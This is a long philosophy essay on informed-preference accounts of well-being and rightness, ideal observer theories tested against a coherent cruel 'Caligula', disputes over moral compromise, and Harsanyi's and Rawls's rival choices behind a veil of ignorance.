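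In 1988 David Velleman raised an objection that doesn't depend on repetition, against Richard Brandt, an earlier defender of informed desire. No human can know everything, so Hannah's mind would have to change greatly before she could. Many different changes would do, and there may be no fact about which of them she would have undergone. One might enlarge her memory and leave her emotions fairly flat. Another might strengthen her imagination until the death of every future patient was as vivid to her as her own grandmother's. She would know the same facts either way, but she might recommend medicine after one change and farming after the other. If there is no fact about which change she would have undergone, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

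How she learns each fact raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. She can learn that surgeons lose patients from a mortality table or from a film of one child dying, but the two won't move her equally. A theorist can specify how vivid the information must be and what form it takes, but he needs a reason for that choice other than that it produces the advice he thinks best for Hannah.

### Building a large change out of small ones

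Railton anticipates part of this problem and sketches two replies in a footnote. He observes that we usually think there is a definite fact about how someone's wants would change if her beliefs changed in limited ways. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change of belief can be made up of many such limited changes, so perhaps we can get from the actual person to A+ one fact at a time.

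Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Loeb's objection gives us reason to doubt that. If Hannah first learns how many people she would save as a doctor, she may decide that saving them is worth the loneliness of the city. If she first learns how lonely she would be, the number of patients may no longer impress her. Having her go over the facts again until her wants settled would probably remove the effect of first impressions. But learning can also change what she cares about, so her wants might settle differently depending on which facts she learned first.

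His other answer is that beliefs and desires vary together. People who want very different careers or ways of life typically have very different beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If we fixed all of A+'s beliefs, we might fix most of his desires too. A general theory of this relationship would even let us work out a person's interests from facts about her, without imagining A+. That would avoid Sobel's problem, because nobody would have to live all those lives.

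This is the more attractive answer, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation might exist partly because people who already want different things learn about different things. It also comes from people who know very little compared with A+, so it is weak evidence about whether complete knowledge would make desires agree. Railton adds in parentheses that he is assuming "a choice of language" for the beliefs. If facts move people differently depending on how they are worded, that choice could decide the result. His two answers make it plausible that small, well-defined questions about a person's good have answers, but they don't show the same for Hannah's choice.

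### Asking less of the informed self

An obvious response is to require less than complete information, as Fumagalli does. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only if being informed means knowing everything there is to know about one's options. If it meant knowing everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Hannah could spend a month in the city, talk to a woman who left the village, and read about medicine, all without having a superhuman mind.

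This makes Velleman's objection much less serious, though she may still want different things after a month in the city in June than after a month there in February. But Loeb identified a problem with it. If we restrict the relevant information to the science of a person's own day, what is good for her implausibly depends on that science. Suppose Lonnie had fallen ill before anybody understood dehydration. Clear fluids would have cured him just as quickly, but no one could have told him so, and on the restricted account it is hard to explain why they were good for him.

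Shemmer keeps the fully informed self but limits what she may want for the actual self. He first asks how she decides. She can't just consult her own wishes. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning good for the neighbour. Nor can we tell her to be benevolent, because that means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is what we are trying to define. And if she imagines that Hannah, the actual self, already has all the information, her advice will suit herself rather than Hannah.

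Shemmer therefore requires that it would be rational for the actual self to adopt a desire on learning that her informed self recommended it. The actual self, or at least someone she has good reason to trust, must be able in principle to see the justification. Without this condition, Hannah's informed self might want her to wake up tomorrow longing to study medicine, with nothing in her past to explain it. Shemmer thinks it would normally be unreasonable to wish such a psychological rift on anyone.

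A man about to drink petrol in the belief that it is gin can easily be given a reason to stop, because someone could show him that it is petrol and he already wants to stay alive. But suppose that he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and wants him to have some. Shemmer argues that the informed self cannot justify this advice, because his liking for vanilla is only an effect that vanilla has on him. That effect gives the actual man a reason to try vanilla only if vanilla serves something he already wants or should want. Promising him a delight he knows from elsewhere doesn't help, since no one could check that the two feelings are alike. The informed self's own tastes may also keep changing, because nobody can know in advance what the next moment of his life will add. The informed self is left with advice based on the actual person's wants, those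 he has good reason to acquire, and publicly available facts about how to satisfy them.

This gives far more definite results. If Hannah already wants above all to relieve suffering, public facts about medicine may show that she should leave. Shemmer thinks his version can also avoid the objection from conflicting points of view, presumably because the advice no longer depends on anyone having lived both lives. But a fulfilment that Hannah could discover only by becoming a doctor doesn't count towards her good.

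Shemmer accepts that this clashes with common sense. In one of his examples, a man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film. The film is good of its kind, but watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a terrible time. We would say a drama would have been better for him. His informed self agrees, but has no justification the man could have accepted before seeing the film. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the desire-based theory of well-being or our intuitions about such cases.

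Shemmer's reasoning seems even harder to accept when applied to the pineapple that Sobel would love but has never tasted. It implies that the pineapple would be no better for Sobel than vanilla is for the man who knows only chocolate. Yet cases like this helped persuade philosophers to count informed preferences in the first place. A defender could treat pleasure as an ordinary psychological fact and let the informed self recommend whatever the actual person would enjoy. Shemmer objects that a desire-based theory is meant to explain pleasure and so can't rely on it. Someone who thinks we can identify pleasure without mentioning desire needn't accept this objection, but she has then moved closer to the view that a person's good is pleasure.

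### Lives that can't be ranked

The remaining reply is to accept that there may be no answer about which life is better for Hannah. On this view, one life is better for her than another if she would recommend it to her actual self however she was informed, provided she ended up with complete, vivid knowledge and sound reasoning. If she would recommend the village after being informed in some of these ways and the city after others, neither life is better for her.

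Railton already allows for ties. A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, and he thinks this makes the person's good pluralistic but not problematic. But two lives can be impossible to rank without being tied. If the village and the city were tied, a slight improvement to the city, such as a nicer flat for Hannah, would make it the better choice. If they can't be ranked, then even with the nicer flat, which one her fully informed self recommends might still depend on how she learned the facts.

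A theory of someone's good needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness needn't give an exact number of hairs. Most of us would hesitate over Hannah's choice too. Many comparisons would come out the same however she was informed. For example, she would presumably prefer the village to a city life in which she died in agony in her first term. How many comparisons stay the same depends on how much the acceptable ways of informing her differ. If one of them left her indifferent to everything except contemplation, very few would. A defender of the theory would have to exclude that way of informing her without assuming that contemplation isn't her good.

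### What this does to rightness

If rightness depends on people's good, gaps in the facts about their good can leave gaps in the facts about what is right. Suppose the government is deciding whether to build a road that would end the isolation of Hannah's village. The road would let ambulances through, a benefit we can value at 4. Its effect on Hannah's own life is worth anything from −10 to +10, depending on how we inform her. The total then lies between −6 and +14, so there is no fact about whether building the road does more good than harm. If the ambulance access were worth 15 instead, the total would lie between +5 and +25, and building the road would be right however we informed her.

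With a hundred villagers like Hannah, the uncertain part could range from −1,000 to +1,000, and the ambulances would have to be worth more than 1,000 to settle the matter. Such gaps will therefore be common where a decision shapes what large numbers of people come to want, as decisions about schooling and religion do. They will be rarer in decisions about basic needs, since almost any informed person would want water for a feverish child.

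Railton can accept some of this. He says we can't know in advance whether every moral judgement is either true or false. If there is sometimes no fact about what is right, a reduction should give no answer in those cases. The sufficiency claim also survives, but it applies to fewer acts. If there is no fact about what a fully informed Hannah would choose, we can't use the claim to judge the road.

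A harder case for Railton is one where his account gives no definite answer but we are confident of one. Suppose that Hannah decides to stay and her uncle has her carried off to medical school by force. Most people would call this wrong without asking which life is better for her. Railton can reply that being abducted is bad for her however we inform her, and that a society where uncles do this would be bad for many other people. But if some ways of informing Hannah make the doctor's life so much better that it outweighs these harms, his account leaves it indeterminate whether the uncle acted wrongly. Anyone who is sure that he did must be relying on something besides Hannah's good, most likely her refusal to go.

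## The fully informed tyrant: whether knowledge removes cruel preferences

The philosopher Allan Gibbard asks us to imagine an "ideally coherent Caligula," based on the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty. This Caligula wants others' suffering for its own sake. He knows every relevant non-moral fact, including exactly how his victims feel. His aims fit together, and he chooses effective means to them. Sharon Street, who has discussed him at length, thinks such a person is entirely possible.

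Full information would probably end much real cruelty. People who torture prisoners often believe that the prisoners are guilty or dangerous, and some would stop if they learned otherwise. Caligula has no such false beliefs, though he might still stop if he really felt what his victims feel. Vivid knowledge of pain often makes us want to end it, but it can also make someone want to inflict it. For example, a man whose boss has humiliated him may want the boss to go through exactly the same thing, partly because he knows how bad it was.

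Caligula is a harder case than Hume's knave. Social reform might put honesty in the knave's interest, but no reform would give Caligula what he wants without anyone suffering.

### What preference-based theories say about Caligula

On Railton's account of a person's good, torturing people seems to be good for Caligula, because a fully informed Caligula would know nothing that made him want his actual self to stop. Railton accepts that his account can have results like this. He thinks it would be wishful thinking to deny that some people may by nature need unappealing things to flourish. He would rather call cruel ends morally bad than deny that they could be part of someone's good. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether Caligula's good should count when we work out what is right.

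If an act were right whenever the person doing it would prefer it when fully informed, everything Caligula does would be right. This is a good reason to consult everyone an act affects. If they must all consent, torture is wrong because the victims would refuse. So Caligula is not a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, which covers only acts that everyone affected would choose. But a unanimity rule also gives Caligula a veto, and he would use it against any act that spared his victims. Defenders of the rule have to explain why the victims' refusal counts and Caligula's doesn't.

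If we judge Caligula's cruelties by adding up preferences, they will usually turn out to be wrong, since his victims have more at stake than he does. But the result can reverse when many people share his preference. Suppose that 50,000 people in an arena want to watch a lion maul a prisoner. If each spectator's preference has a strength of 1 and the prisoner's preference against it has a strength of 20,000, the total favours the mauling by 30,000. Even if Caligula watched alone, his enjoyment would count slightly in favour of the mauling, so it would be a little less bad than if he had been bored.

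An ideal judge could avoid these results, provided that the judge isn't like Caligula. Caligula is already fully informed, so the judge needs some further quality, and the obvious candidate is impartiality.

### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth gave the best-known account of such a judge in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). He held, in a formula quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, that to apply a moral term to something is to say that "any ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. If the term is "wrong", the reaction is presumably some kind of disapproval. The observer needn't exist, just as a lump of sugar can be soluble without ever touching water.

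Firth's claim is about what moral words mean, which makes it bolder than Railton's. He used "absolutism" to mean that the meaning of these words doesn't vary with the speaker. If "torture is wrong" meant "I disapprove of torture", Caligula could deny it without contradicting his victims. On Firth's theory he does contradict them, because they are all talking about the same ideal observer.

Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. He is also "omnipercipient", meaning he can imagine each fact as vividly as if he were perceiving it. He is disinterested, so he doesn't favour a child or a country because it is his own, though he may have general interests, such as wanting people to be healthy. He is dispassionate, so he feels no jealousy, personal hatred or other emotion directed at particular individuals. He is consistent, so he reacts to the same act the same way each time he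 considers it. Otherwise he is a normal human being.

Firth arrived at these traits by considering what we ordinarily expect of a good moral judge. We discount the opinion of a juror who slept through the evidence or is the defendant's brother. Jason Kawall (2013) says that such theorists choose traits that would remove common flaws in people's reactions, such as false beliefs and bias. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* similarly claims that it would be peculiar to disapprove of an act while believing that one was mistaken about the non-moral facts.

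Firth conceded that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that we then can't tell how the observer would react, or why his reactions should matter to us. Kawall answers the first objection in an earlier article, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006). He argues that we only need to predict the observer's reactions reliably, much as we can learn to predict what a bat will do without having echolocation ourselves. We can say, for example, that torture would appall the observer as it appalls us. This is reasonable if the observer shares our basic sympathies, but the example of Caligula gives us reason to ask whether he must.

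### Whether an impartial judge could approve of cruelty

The ordinary Caligula isn't disinterested, because he exempts himself from the suffering he wants for others. A Caligula without this exemption would want everyone to suffer, himself included, and wouldn't care who suffered first. He would bear no grudges and have no favourites. He would seem to satisfy all of Firth's conditions except possibly the last.

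The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* distinguishes impartiality in the broadest sense, a formal notion, from moral impartiality, which is substantive and disputed. The impartial sadist is formally impartial because his choices don't depend on who anyone is. We might say that he isn't morally impartial, because he doesn't treat people's interests as worth protecting, but then we have used a moral idea to choose whose preferences determine what is right.

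Firth considered giving his observer love and compassion but decided against it. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) quotes his reason, that these virtues may make someone a better person without making him a better judge. Firth thought they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to go with them. This underrates compassion. A compassionate judge who notices that a prisoner is in pain also wants the pain to stop, and neither knowledge nor disinterestedness guarantees that desire.

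Campbell reports that Richard Henson objected to Firth's theory in 1956, saying he saw no reason to suppose Firth's observer would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. Firth can reply that the observer is normal, and that normal people do approve of this. But what counts as normal can change. Campbell imagines a freak accident that kills everyone except sadists and psychopaths. Sadism would then be normal, so on Firth's account cruelty might become right.

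Firth's defenders could avoid this by tying the standard to people who are normal now, in the actual world, which would make the survivors' reactions irrelevant. But our own history might have gone differently. David Lewis remarked that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", and that we would then have used the word "value" just as we do now and correctly called those things values. Lewis found this disturbing but accepted a theory of this type.

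On Firth's formula, torture is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. If even one ideal observer were a sadist who approved of torture, "torture is wrong" would be false, however many others disapproved. "Torture is right" would also be false, because the others disapprove. Disagreement between observers therefore doesn't produce contradictions, but it leaves the disputed act neither right nor wrong. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, thinks that if ideal observers would agree about only some issues, the theory supports a position between objectivism and extreme relativism. That position is tolerable if they disagree only about minor matters such as table manners, but not if they disagree about torture.

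### Adding benevolence

We could require the observer to be benevolent, but then we seem to be choosing him by a moral standard, which leads back to Shafer-Landau's dilemma. Jonathan Harrison, quoted by Campbell, accused ideal observer theorists of "rigging the election". On this charge, we choose traits we approve of, and if the observer doesn't share our views, we redefine him until he does.

Campbell openly makes his observer benevolent. The observer knows the relevant facts, reasons well, and cares about the welfare of all conscious creatures impartially and for its own sake. He has only the psychology that this requires, so he has no hidden cruelty. For Campbell, something is morally valuable because it would draw a suitable response from this observer.

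Campbell answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that the words "morally valuable" don't appear in his description of the observer. We can say what it is to care about someone's welfare without mentioning morality, much as we can say what it is to care about football. He concedes that we choose a benevolent observer because of what we already believe about morality, but he thinks this is harmless if we are proposing a revised concept rather than analysing the one we have. Our existing beliefs show roughly what morality is about, and an observer who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia would be useless because morality isn't about that.

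Campbell borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bruce Brower. A theory of this kind would fail if the facts about value were settled independently of anyone's responses, but not merely because we used our existing beliefs about value to build it. Campbell adds that philosophers who believe in independent moral facts also start from their feelings about particular cases, such as killings, and work towards general principles.

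This answers the charge that the definition is circular, but it is less successful in showing that the observer's responses explain anything. Suppose someone defines "shmoral value" by the responses of the impartial sadist. Her definition is no more circular than Campbell's, and the best reason to reject it is that people's welfare is good and their misery isn't. But then we could drop the observer and say that acts are good insofar as they improve people's lives. Campbell ends up with a form of utilitarianism, and he recommends giving up talk of right and wrong and speaking only of better and worse, so his proposal isn't a reduction of rightness.

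Kawall's 2006 article, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, also considers a version on which an act is right if an omniscient and explicitly virtuous observer would approve of it in a certain way. This observer is easier to predict because we can learn from admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York during the Depression. The article acknowledges that this version needs an account of the virtues that doesn't depend on rightness. Compassion might be definable as a tendency to feel and act in certain ways. Justice is more difficult, since a just person is usually defined as someone who gives people what they are rightly owed.

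Ben-Moshe draws on Adam Smith to try to derive a humane judge without stipulating one. According to Smith, we notice that other people judge us, learn to see ourselves through their eyes, and discover that some of them are ignorant or biased. Because we want to deserve praise and not just receive it, we imagine a better-informed spectator with no stake in the matter. At first this spectator may do no more than apply our own society's standards fairly. In a slave society, he might count only slaveholders' interests. Ben-Moshe argues that once we stop arbitrarily limiting who counts as "other people", the spectator must also take up the slaves' point of view, and will condemn slavery.

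This judge comes from ordinary human psychology, so he is less mysterious than Firth's. He also approves by sympathising with people, which makes it hard for him to side with a torturer. But he is humane because the people who imagine him already sympathise with one another and want to deserve approval. Caligula has no reason to imagine such a spectator, or to care what the spectator thinks. If most human beings had been like Caligula, they probably would not have imagined this spectator either.

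### Excluding cruel preferences

A benevolent judge still has to decide whether Caligula's enjoyment of cruelty counts. If it is part of his welfare, a judge who cares about everyone's welfare cares about it too. If enough spectators enjoyed watching a lion kill someone in the arena, such a judge might reluctantly allow it.

In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi dealt with this by excluding clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In the arena, the 50,000 spectators' wish to see the prisoner suffer then counts for nothing. Only the prisoner's preference remains, so the total is 20,000 against the mauling.

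Harsanyi could say which preferences he excludes without using moral terms, by defining an antisocial preference as a wish, for its own sake, that someone else be worse off. But this definition covers both Caligula and a woman who wants the man who attacked her to suffer in prison, and many people would hesitate to put her wish in the same category as Caligula's. If we count her resentment because it is justified and ignore his malice because it isn't, we are using a moral standard. Excluding both keeps the definition free of morality, but we still need a reason for excluding them.

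Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't require us to help one person hurt another. He thought that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it. This idea is attractive, but it rejects the preferences on moral grounds. They are as real and as well informed as any others, and the only thing wrong with them is that they are preferences for hurting people.

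The kidney donor's case gave us an independent reason to count only preferences about a person's own life. Using this restriction as a neutral filter would exclude a mother's wish that her son recover, and it may not exclude the spectators' preferences. They can say they want an exciting afternoon, which is a preference about their own lives.

### Whether fully rational people would agree

All these repairs assume that Caligula could exist. Michael Smith has argued that a fully rational person would not be like Caligula. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith holds that what we have reason to do is what our fully rational selves would want us to do, and that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He thinks that if they wouldn't, there are no moral facts of the sort we ordinarily believe in.

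Smith thinks a rational person must be not only informed and efficient but also try to make her desires coherent and unified, by looking for general desires that explain and justify her particular ones. Smith hopes that people who did this thoroughly would end up agreeing, and he points to disputes over slavery and the rights of women, where argument has already helped settle what once looked like permanent disagreements.

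The history is encouraging, but it involves people who already had much in common. Many defenders of slavery cared about fairness and suffering and made excuses for ignoring them, so their opponents had something to appeal to. Caligula makes no such excuses, so his opponents can't appeal to him in the same way. A demand for unified desires doesn't obviously count against him either, since the desires of a person with a single ruling aim are about as unified as desires can be. Smith could say that such an aim is irrational in itself, but he would then be adding a requirement about what to want.

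Lewis and Richard Brandt were less optimistic. For Lewis, roughly, a thing is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. He left open whether everyone would respond alike. If they wouldn't, "we" means the speaker and people with similar dispositions, which excludes Caligula. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He accepted that different desires might survive in different people, so that a selfish person and a benevolent one might support different moral codes.

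Street also accepts that people may not converge. She thinks that a person's reasons follow from that person's own values, so the coherent Caligula has most reason to torture people. We have reasons of our own to stop him, and his coherence doesn't oblige us to respect his aims. She also uses the case against philosophers who believe in moral truths independent of everyone's attitudes. Believing that our values match such truths, she says, is like believing that we have won a lottery, since Caligula would be just as confident that his do. One answer is that someone who thinks it obvious that pain is bad has no reason to start by treating cruelty as equally likely to be correct.

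Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends a view close to Street's and tries to explain how we can still disagree with Caligula. Barros uses non-indexical contextualism, an idea from the philosophy of language, according to which "Caligula has reason to torture" expresses the same claim whoever says it, but whether it is true depends on the speaker's values. Caligula asserts the claim that we deny, so we contradict each other, though each of us speaks truly by our own values.

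This allows for disagreement in words, but many people will feel that it leaves out what they most wanted to say, that Caligula is mistaken and they are not. Barros suspects that people want moral questions to have definite answers more than they want those answers to hold for everyone, but concedes that the available evidence is inconclusive.

### Compromising over tennis and over cruelty

Enoch argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that our behaviour in moral disputes counts against theories that base morality on preferences or other responses. Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one prefers tennis and the other a film. They should take turns or toss a coin, and it would be wrong for either to insist. But suppose they have to settle on a plan together and disagree about whether it is all right to cause dogs serious pain. The one who objects should stand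 her ground rather than toss a coin, much as she might if she knew the way to her grandmother's house and her friend had it wrong.

*Robust realism* (2026), a course handout on Enoch's book, sets this out as a proof by contradiction. It assumes that moral judgements merely report preferences, like a preference for tennis. Moral conflicts would then be conflicts of preference, which should be settled even-handedly. But in moral conflicts we are often allowed, or even required, to stand our ground, so the assumption must be false.

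As the handout observes, nobody holds the crude view that the argument refutes. Enoch thinks the argument extends to any theory on which moral facts depend on our responses. But Firth can reply that the friends are disagreeing about how an ideal observer would react, and that if one of them is right about this, she needn't compromise. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) makes the related point that Firth can explain genuine disagreement because his observer's reactions are the same whoever is speaking. Railton can say something similar, since he makes rightness depend on everyone's interests, not on what the two friends want.

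The fully informed tyrant is a bigger problem for relativists. If Caligula and his opponents would still disagree after learning everything, a relativist can't say that one side has the facts wrong, so there seems to be no better way to decide what happens to the dog than tossing a coin.

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, reply to Enoch that many conflicting preferences create no pressure to compromise. If you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. If I would like there to be more stars and you like the sky as it is, neither of us has to become indifferent. The friends should compromise about the afternoon because they both want to spend it together. Enoch admits that his principle has many exceptions, but Manne and Sobel think that if it is limited to cases where people need to coordinate, it is too narrow to show that moral disputes differ from disputes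 over preferences in general.

Manne and Sobel also think Enoch compares unlike cases. In his factual disputes, one person is right and has better grounds for her belief. The nearest equivalent for preferences is a dispute between someone whose preference is well informed and reflects what she really wants, and someone whose preference is neither well informed nor a reflection of what she really wants. In that dispute, they feel that the informed person is under less pressure to be even-handed. This helps theories based on informed preferences when people are ignorant, but not against Caligula, whose preferences are as well informed as anyone's.

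Their own explanation is that we may refuse to compromise when it is especially important that we get our way, whether or not the dispute is moral. Two volunteers who disagree about whether it is morally better to help an amateur film society or to teach tennis to troubled teenagers should compromise, although their disagreement is moral. But if a friend wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog because he agrees that it is wrong, we should refuse rather than toss a coin, even though only our preferences conflict.

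Manne and Sobel give another example, in which a couple share their meals. He wants to add shrimp to their vegetarian diet, and she objects just as strongly. They think she may refuse whether she believes eating shrimp is wrong or just finds it disgusting, because having a veto over what we eat matters more than being able to eat whatever we like.

These cases weaken Enoch's argument because they show that people can have good reason not to compromise even when only preferences are at stake. But the reply depends on what makes something important. It can't just be how much somebody cares, because Caligula may care about torture as much as his victims care about avoiding it. Manne and Sobel allow for importance that isn't importance to any particular person, and they leave open whether response-based theories can explain it. A relativist could say that the victims' safety is more important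 by our values, but Caligula could say the opposite by his. Firth could appeal to the observer's reactions, but they favour the victims only if the observer cares about suffering in the right way, and Firth declined to make that one of the observer's traits.

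## Six people on the tracks and a lottery for organs: choosing without knowing one's own place

A kidnapper is about to tie six people to trolley tracks, five to the main track and one to a sidetrack. A runaway trolley is coming down the main track, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down the sidetrack. Before the six learn their places, they vote on whether she should pull it. Each has a 5/6 chance of living if she does and a 1/6 chance if she doesn't, so if they care only about staying alive, they all vote for her to pull it.

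Each of the six looks after only herself, but since she could turn out to be any of them, she has to consider what happens to all six. So none of them has to be kind for this to work. Campbell, by contrast, had to make his ideal observer benevolent, because an impartial judge could still want everyone to suffer.

In the online essay *what is ethics?*, Clay Shentrup uses this example and concludes from the vote that unanimous selfish preference under uncertainty "just is" what "ethical" means. He therefore sees our reluctance to cause one death to prevent five as an irrational bias. He also thinks this definition makes ethics measurable, since we can observe that people prefer a 10% chance of death to a 20% chance.

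### Informed about everything but oneself

Shentrup also claims that an outcome can't be unethical if fully informed people would freely choose it for themselves and would still choose it in hindsight. This is a version of the sufficiency claim, and the vote on the tracks doesn't meet its condition. The six aren't fully informed, because they don't know where they will be. Once they find out, the person on the sidetrack will want the bystander to leave the lever alone. Pulling the lever has everyone's support ex ante, before they know their places, but ex post, when they all know, five support it and one opposes it.

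Information improved Lonnie's preferences, but the people on the tracks agree only because they don't know their own places, which is what each of them would most like to know. A theorist who relies on such votes needs a reason for withholding that information. The obvious reason is that not knowing makes people impartial, but then the theorist is relying on a moral ideal of impartiality as well as on what people prefer.

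It also matters whether the ignorance is real. The kidnapper's six victims don't know their places, so pulling the lever improves each one's prospects. But suppose the person on the sidetrack is a railway worker who always repairs that track. She was never going to be one of the five, so pulling the lever was never in her interest. We can ask how she would have voted if she hadn't known who she was, but then we are asking her to set her interests aside.

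Shentrup replies that selfish people have their own reasons to support fair rules. He imagines an island of psychopaths and argues that they would still set up courts and ban theft, because each of them might be robbed. He adds that even the rich can rarely be certain they will never need a safety net. That seems right, but real uncertainty seldom gives people an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. A billionaire might have one chance in ten thousand of becoming poor in a country where one person in ten is poor. If she votes selfishly, she will give the poor far less weight than she would if she had an equal chance of being anyone.

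### Harsanyi's average and Rawls's minimum

John Harsanyi worked out the general case in the 1950s. Suppose there are n people, and a policy x would give the first a utility of u₁(x), the second u₂(x), and so on. Someone with an equal chance of being each of them has a 1/n chance of getting each of these utilities. Her expected utility is therefore

(1/n)u₁(x) + (1/n)u₂(x) + … + (1/n)uₙ(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n,

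which is the average utility of the n people. If she picks the policy with the highest expected utility for herself, she picks the one with the highest average. When every policy concerns the same n people, that policy also has the highest total, so a selfish person who might be anyone chooses as a utilitarian would.

Harsanyi used "utility" in a technical sense that he took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We give a person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. If she would be equally satisfied with a quiet job for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the quiet job has a utility of 0.7 for her. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign such numbers to all her outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher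 expected utility.

John Rawls, who introduced the phrase "veil of ignorance" for this kind of choice, argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people behind the veil would instead protect whoever ends up worst off. This rule is called "maximin" because it maximises the minimum. The two approaches lead to different choices among the following policies for three people.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
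|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 10, 10, 10 | 16, 16, 1 |
| Average payoff | 10 | 11 |
| Lowest payoff | 10 | 1 |
| Average square root of payoff | 3.16 | 3 |

If the payoffs are utilities, Harsanyi's chooser picks B, which has the higher average, and Rawls's rule picks A, which has the higher minimum.

Rawls recommended maximin for choosing a society's basic institutions, not for everyday decisions. His choosers don't know the odds of ending up in any particular position, so they can't calculate an average. They also expect to be satisfied with a decent minimum, and they know that some of the alternatives could be unbearable.

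Harsanyi replied in 1975 with the example of someone who has a dull, badly paid job in New York and is offered a much better one in Chicago. To take it, she has to fly, and the plane might crash. If she followed maximin and judged each option by its worst outcome, she would stay in New York. Shentrup similarly says that people insure themselves against some risks but not all, and concludes that their behaviour has refuted maximin. This is good evidence about everyday risks, but weaker evidence about a single choice, with unknown odds, that will shape a person's whole life.

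Maximin doesn't settle whether to pull the lever, because the worst-off person dies either way. A defender of maximin could add that when the worst outcomes are equal, we should compare the next worst, and then she too would favour pulling it.

Rawls also objected that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, illustrates this with a family that could move to the city so that a disabled child can have an arduous treatment. If they have only one child, they should ask whether the long-term benefits to that child outweigh the short-term losses. If they have two, and the losses would fall on the child who isn't disabled, Steuwer thinks the parents may plausibly move even when the losses are somewhat greater than the benefits, so they can't settle the matter just by adding up benefits and losses.

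The objection is older than utilitarianism's classic texts. Steuwer traces it to Richard Price, who asked in 1758 why making many people miserable and a greater number happy should differ from giving one person more enjoyment than suffering. Price found it shocking to treat the two alike.

Harsanyi's chooser seems to do that. She treats six people's fates as six possible futures of her own, and so turns a conflict between people into a gamble within one life. Harsanyi could answer that she knows they are six people, and that she gives herself an equal chance of being each in order to give them equal weight. But even if they deserve equal weight, we may doubt that giving it to them means adding up their gains and losses.

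### What the utilities measure

If the payoffs in the table are instead incomes, and each person's utility is the square root of her income, then the average utility is about 3.16 under A and (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3 under B. Harsanyi's chooser therefore switches to A. She is still maximising average utility, not following Rawls's rule, and she switches only because the utilities have changed.

Someone's utility might be the square root of her income for either of two reasons. Perhaps money does her less and less good as she gets richer, so that an income of 16 is only four times as good for her as an income of 1. Or perhaps every extra unit does her the same amount of good, but she dislikes risk and so prefers a guaranteed 10 to a 2/3 chance of 16 and a 1/3 chance of 1. Both kinds of people make the same choices between gambles, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives them the same utilities.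 But a utilitarian who adds up how well off people are has to treat them differently. A does more good if the three people are of the first kind, while B does more, by 33 to 30, if they are of the second.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark based an objection to Harsanyi on this. His chooser maximises average utility, where utilities are numbers that represent preferences between gambles. Without a further argument that these numbers also measure how well off people are, Harsanyi hasn't reached utilitarianism. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) identifies the missing premise as "Bernoulli's hypothesis", on which the ratios between differences in a person's utility match the ratios between differences in her well-being. Sen and Weymark reject it, while John Broome and Greaves have defended it.

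Preference theorists may find the hypothesis easier to accept than others do. If a person's good depends on her informed preferences, and she would rather have a guaranteed 10 than the gamble, they have little ground for saying that the gamble is better for her. But they then have to accept that attitudes to risk can help determine what is right. Policy A might be right in a cautious society and policy B in a bold one, even if both societies had the same incomes and their members got the same enjoyment from them.

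### One person's scale and another's

Harsanyi's chooser also needs to compare utilities between people, but the method for measuring them doesn't allow this. It puts each person's outcomes on a scale from 0 for her worst to 1 for her best, and there is no reason to think that one person's 0.7 is worth the same as another's.

To solve this, Harsanyi appealed to preferences about being other people. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Such "extended preferences" rank one person's situation against another's, which is what the chooser needs. They are less peculiar than they sound, since we understand what it means to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, even though he can't become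 either.

People's extended preferences may differ, as the unbeliever's and the angler's did over the shrine and the river. Harsanyi thought that everyone ultimately has the same ones. Greaves and Lederman think this is false on the usual, fairly modest understanding of being informed and rational. They also argue that, even if we can combine different people's extended preferences, the approach will either conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, leave many comparisons between people without an answer, or have to explain well-being by preferences in a holistic way that they find deeply unattractive.

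Shentrup thinks we can avoid the problem. He imagines two bags of banknotes in yen, euros and dollars. He says that if we have to draw a note at random and know only the average size of the notes in each bag, we should choose the bag with the higher average, even if we can't convert between the currencies.

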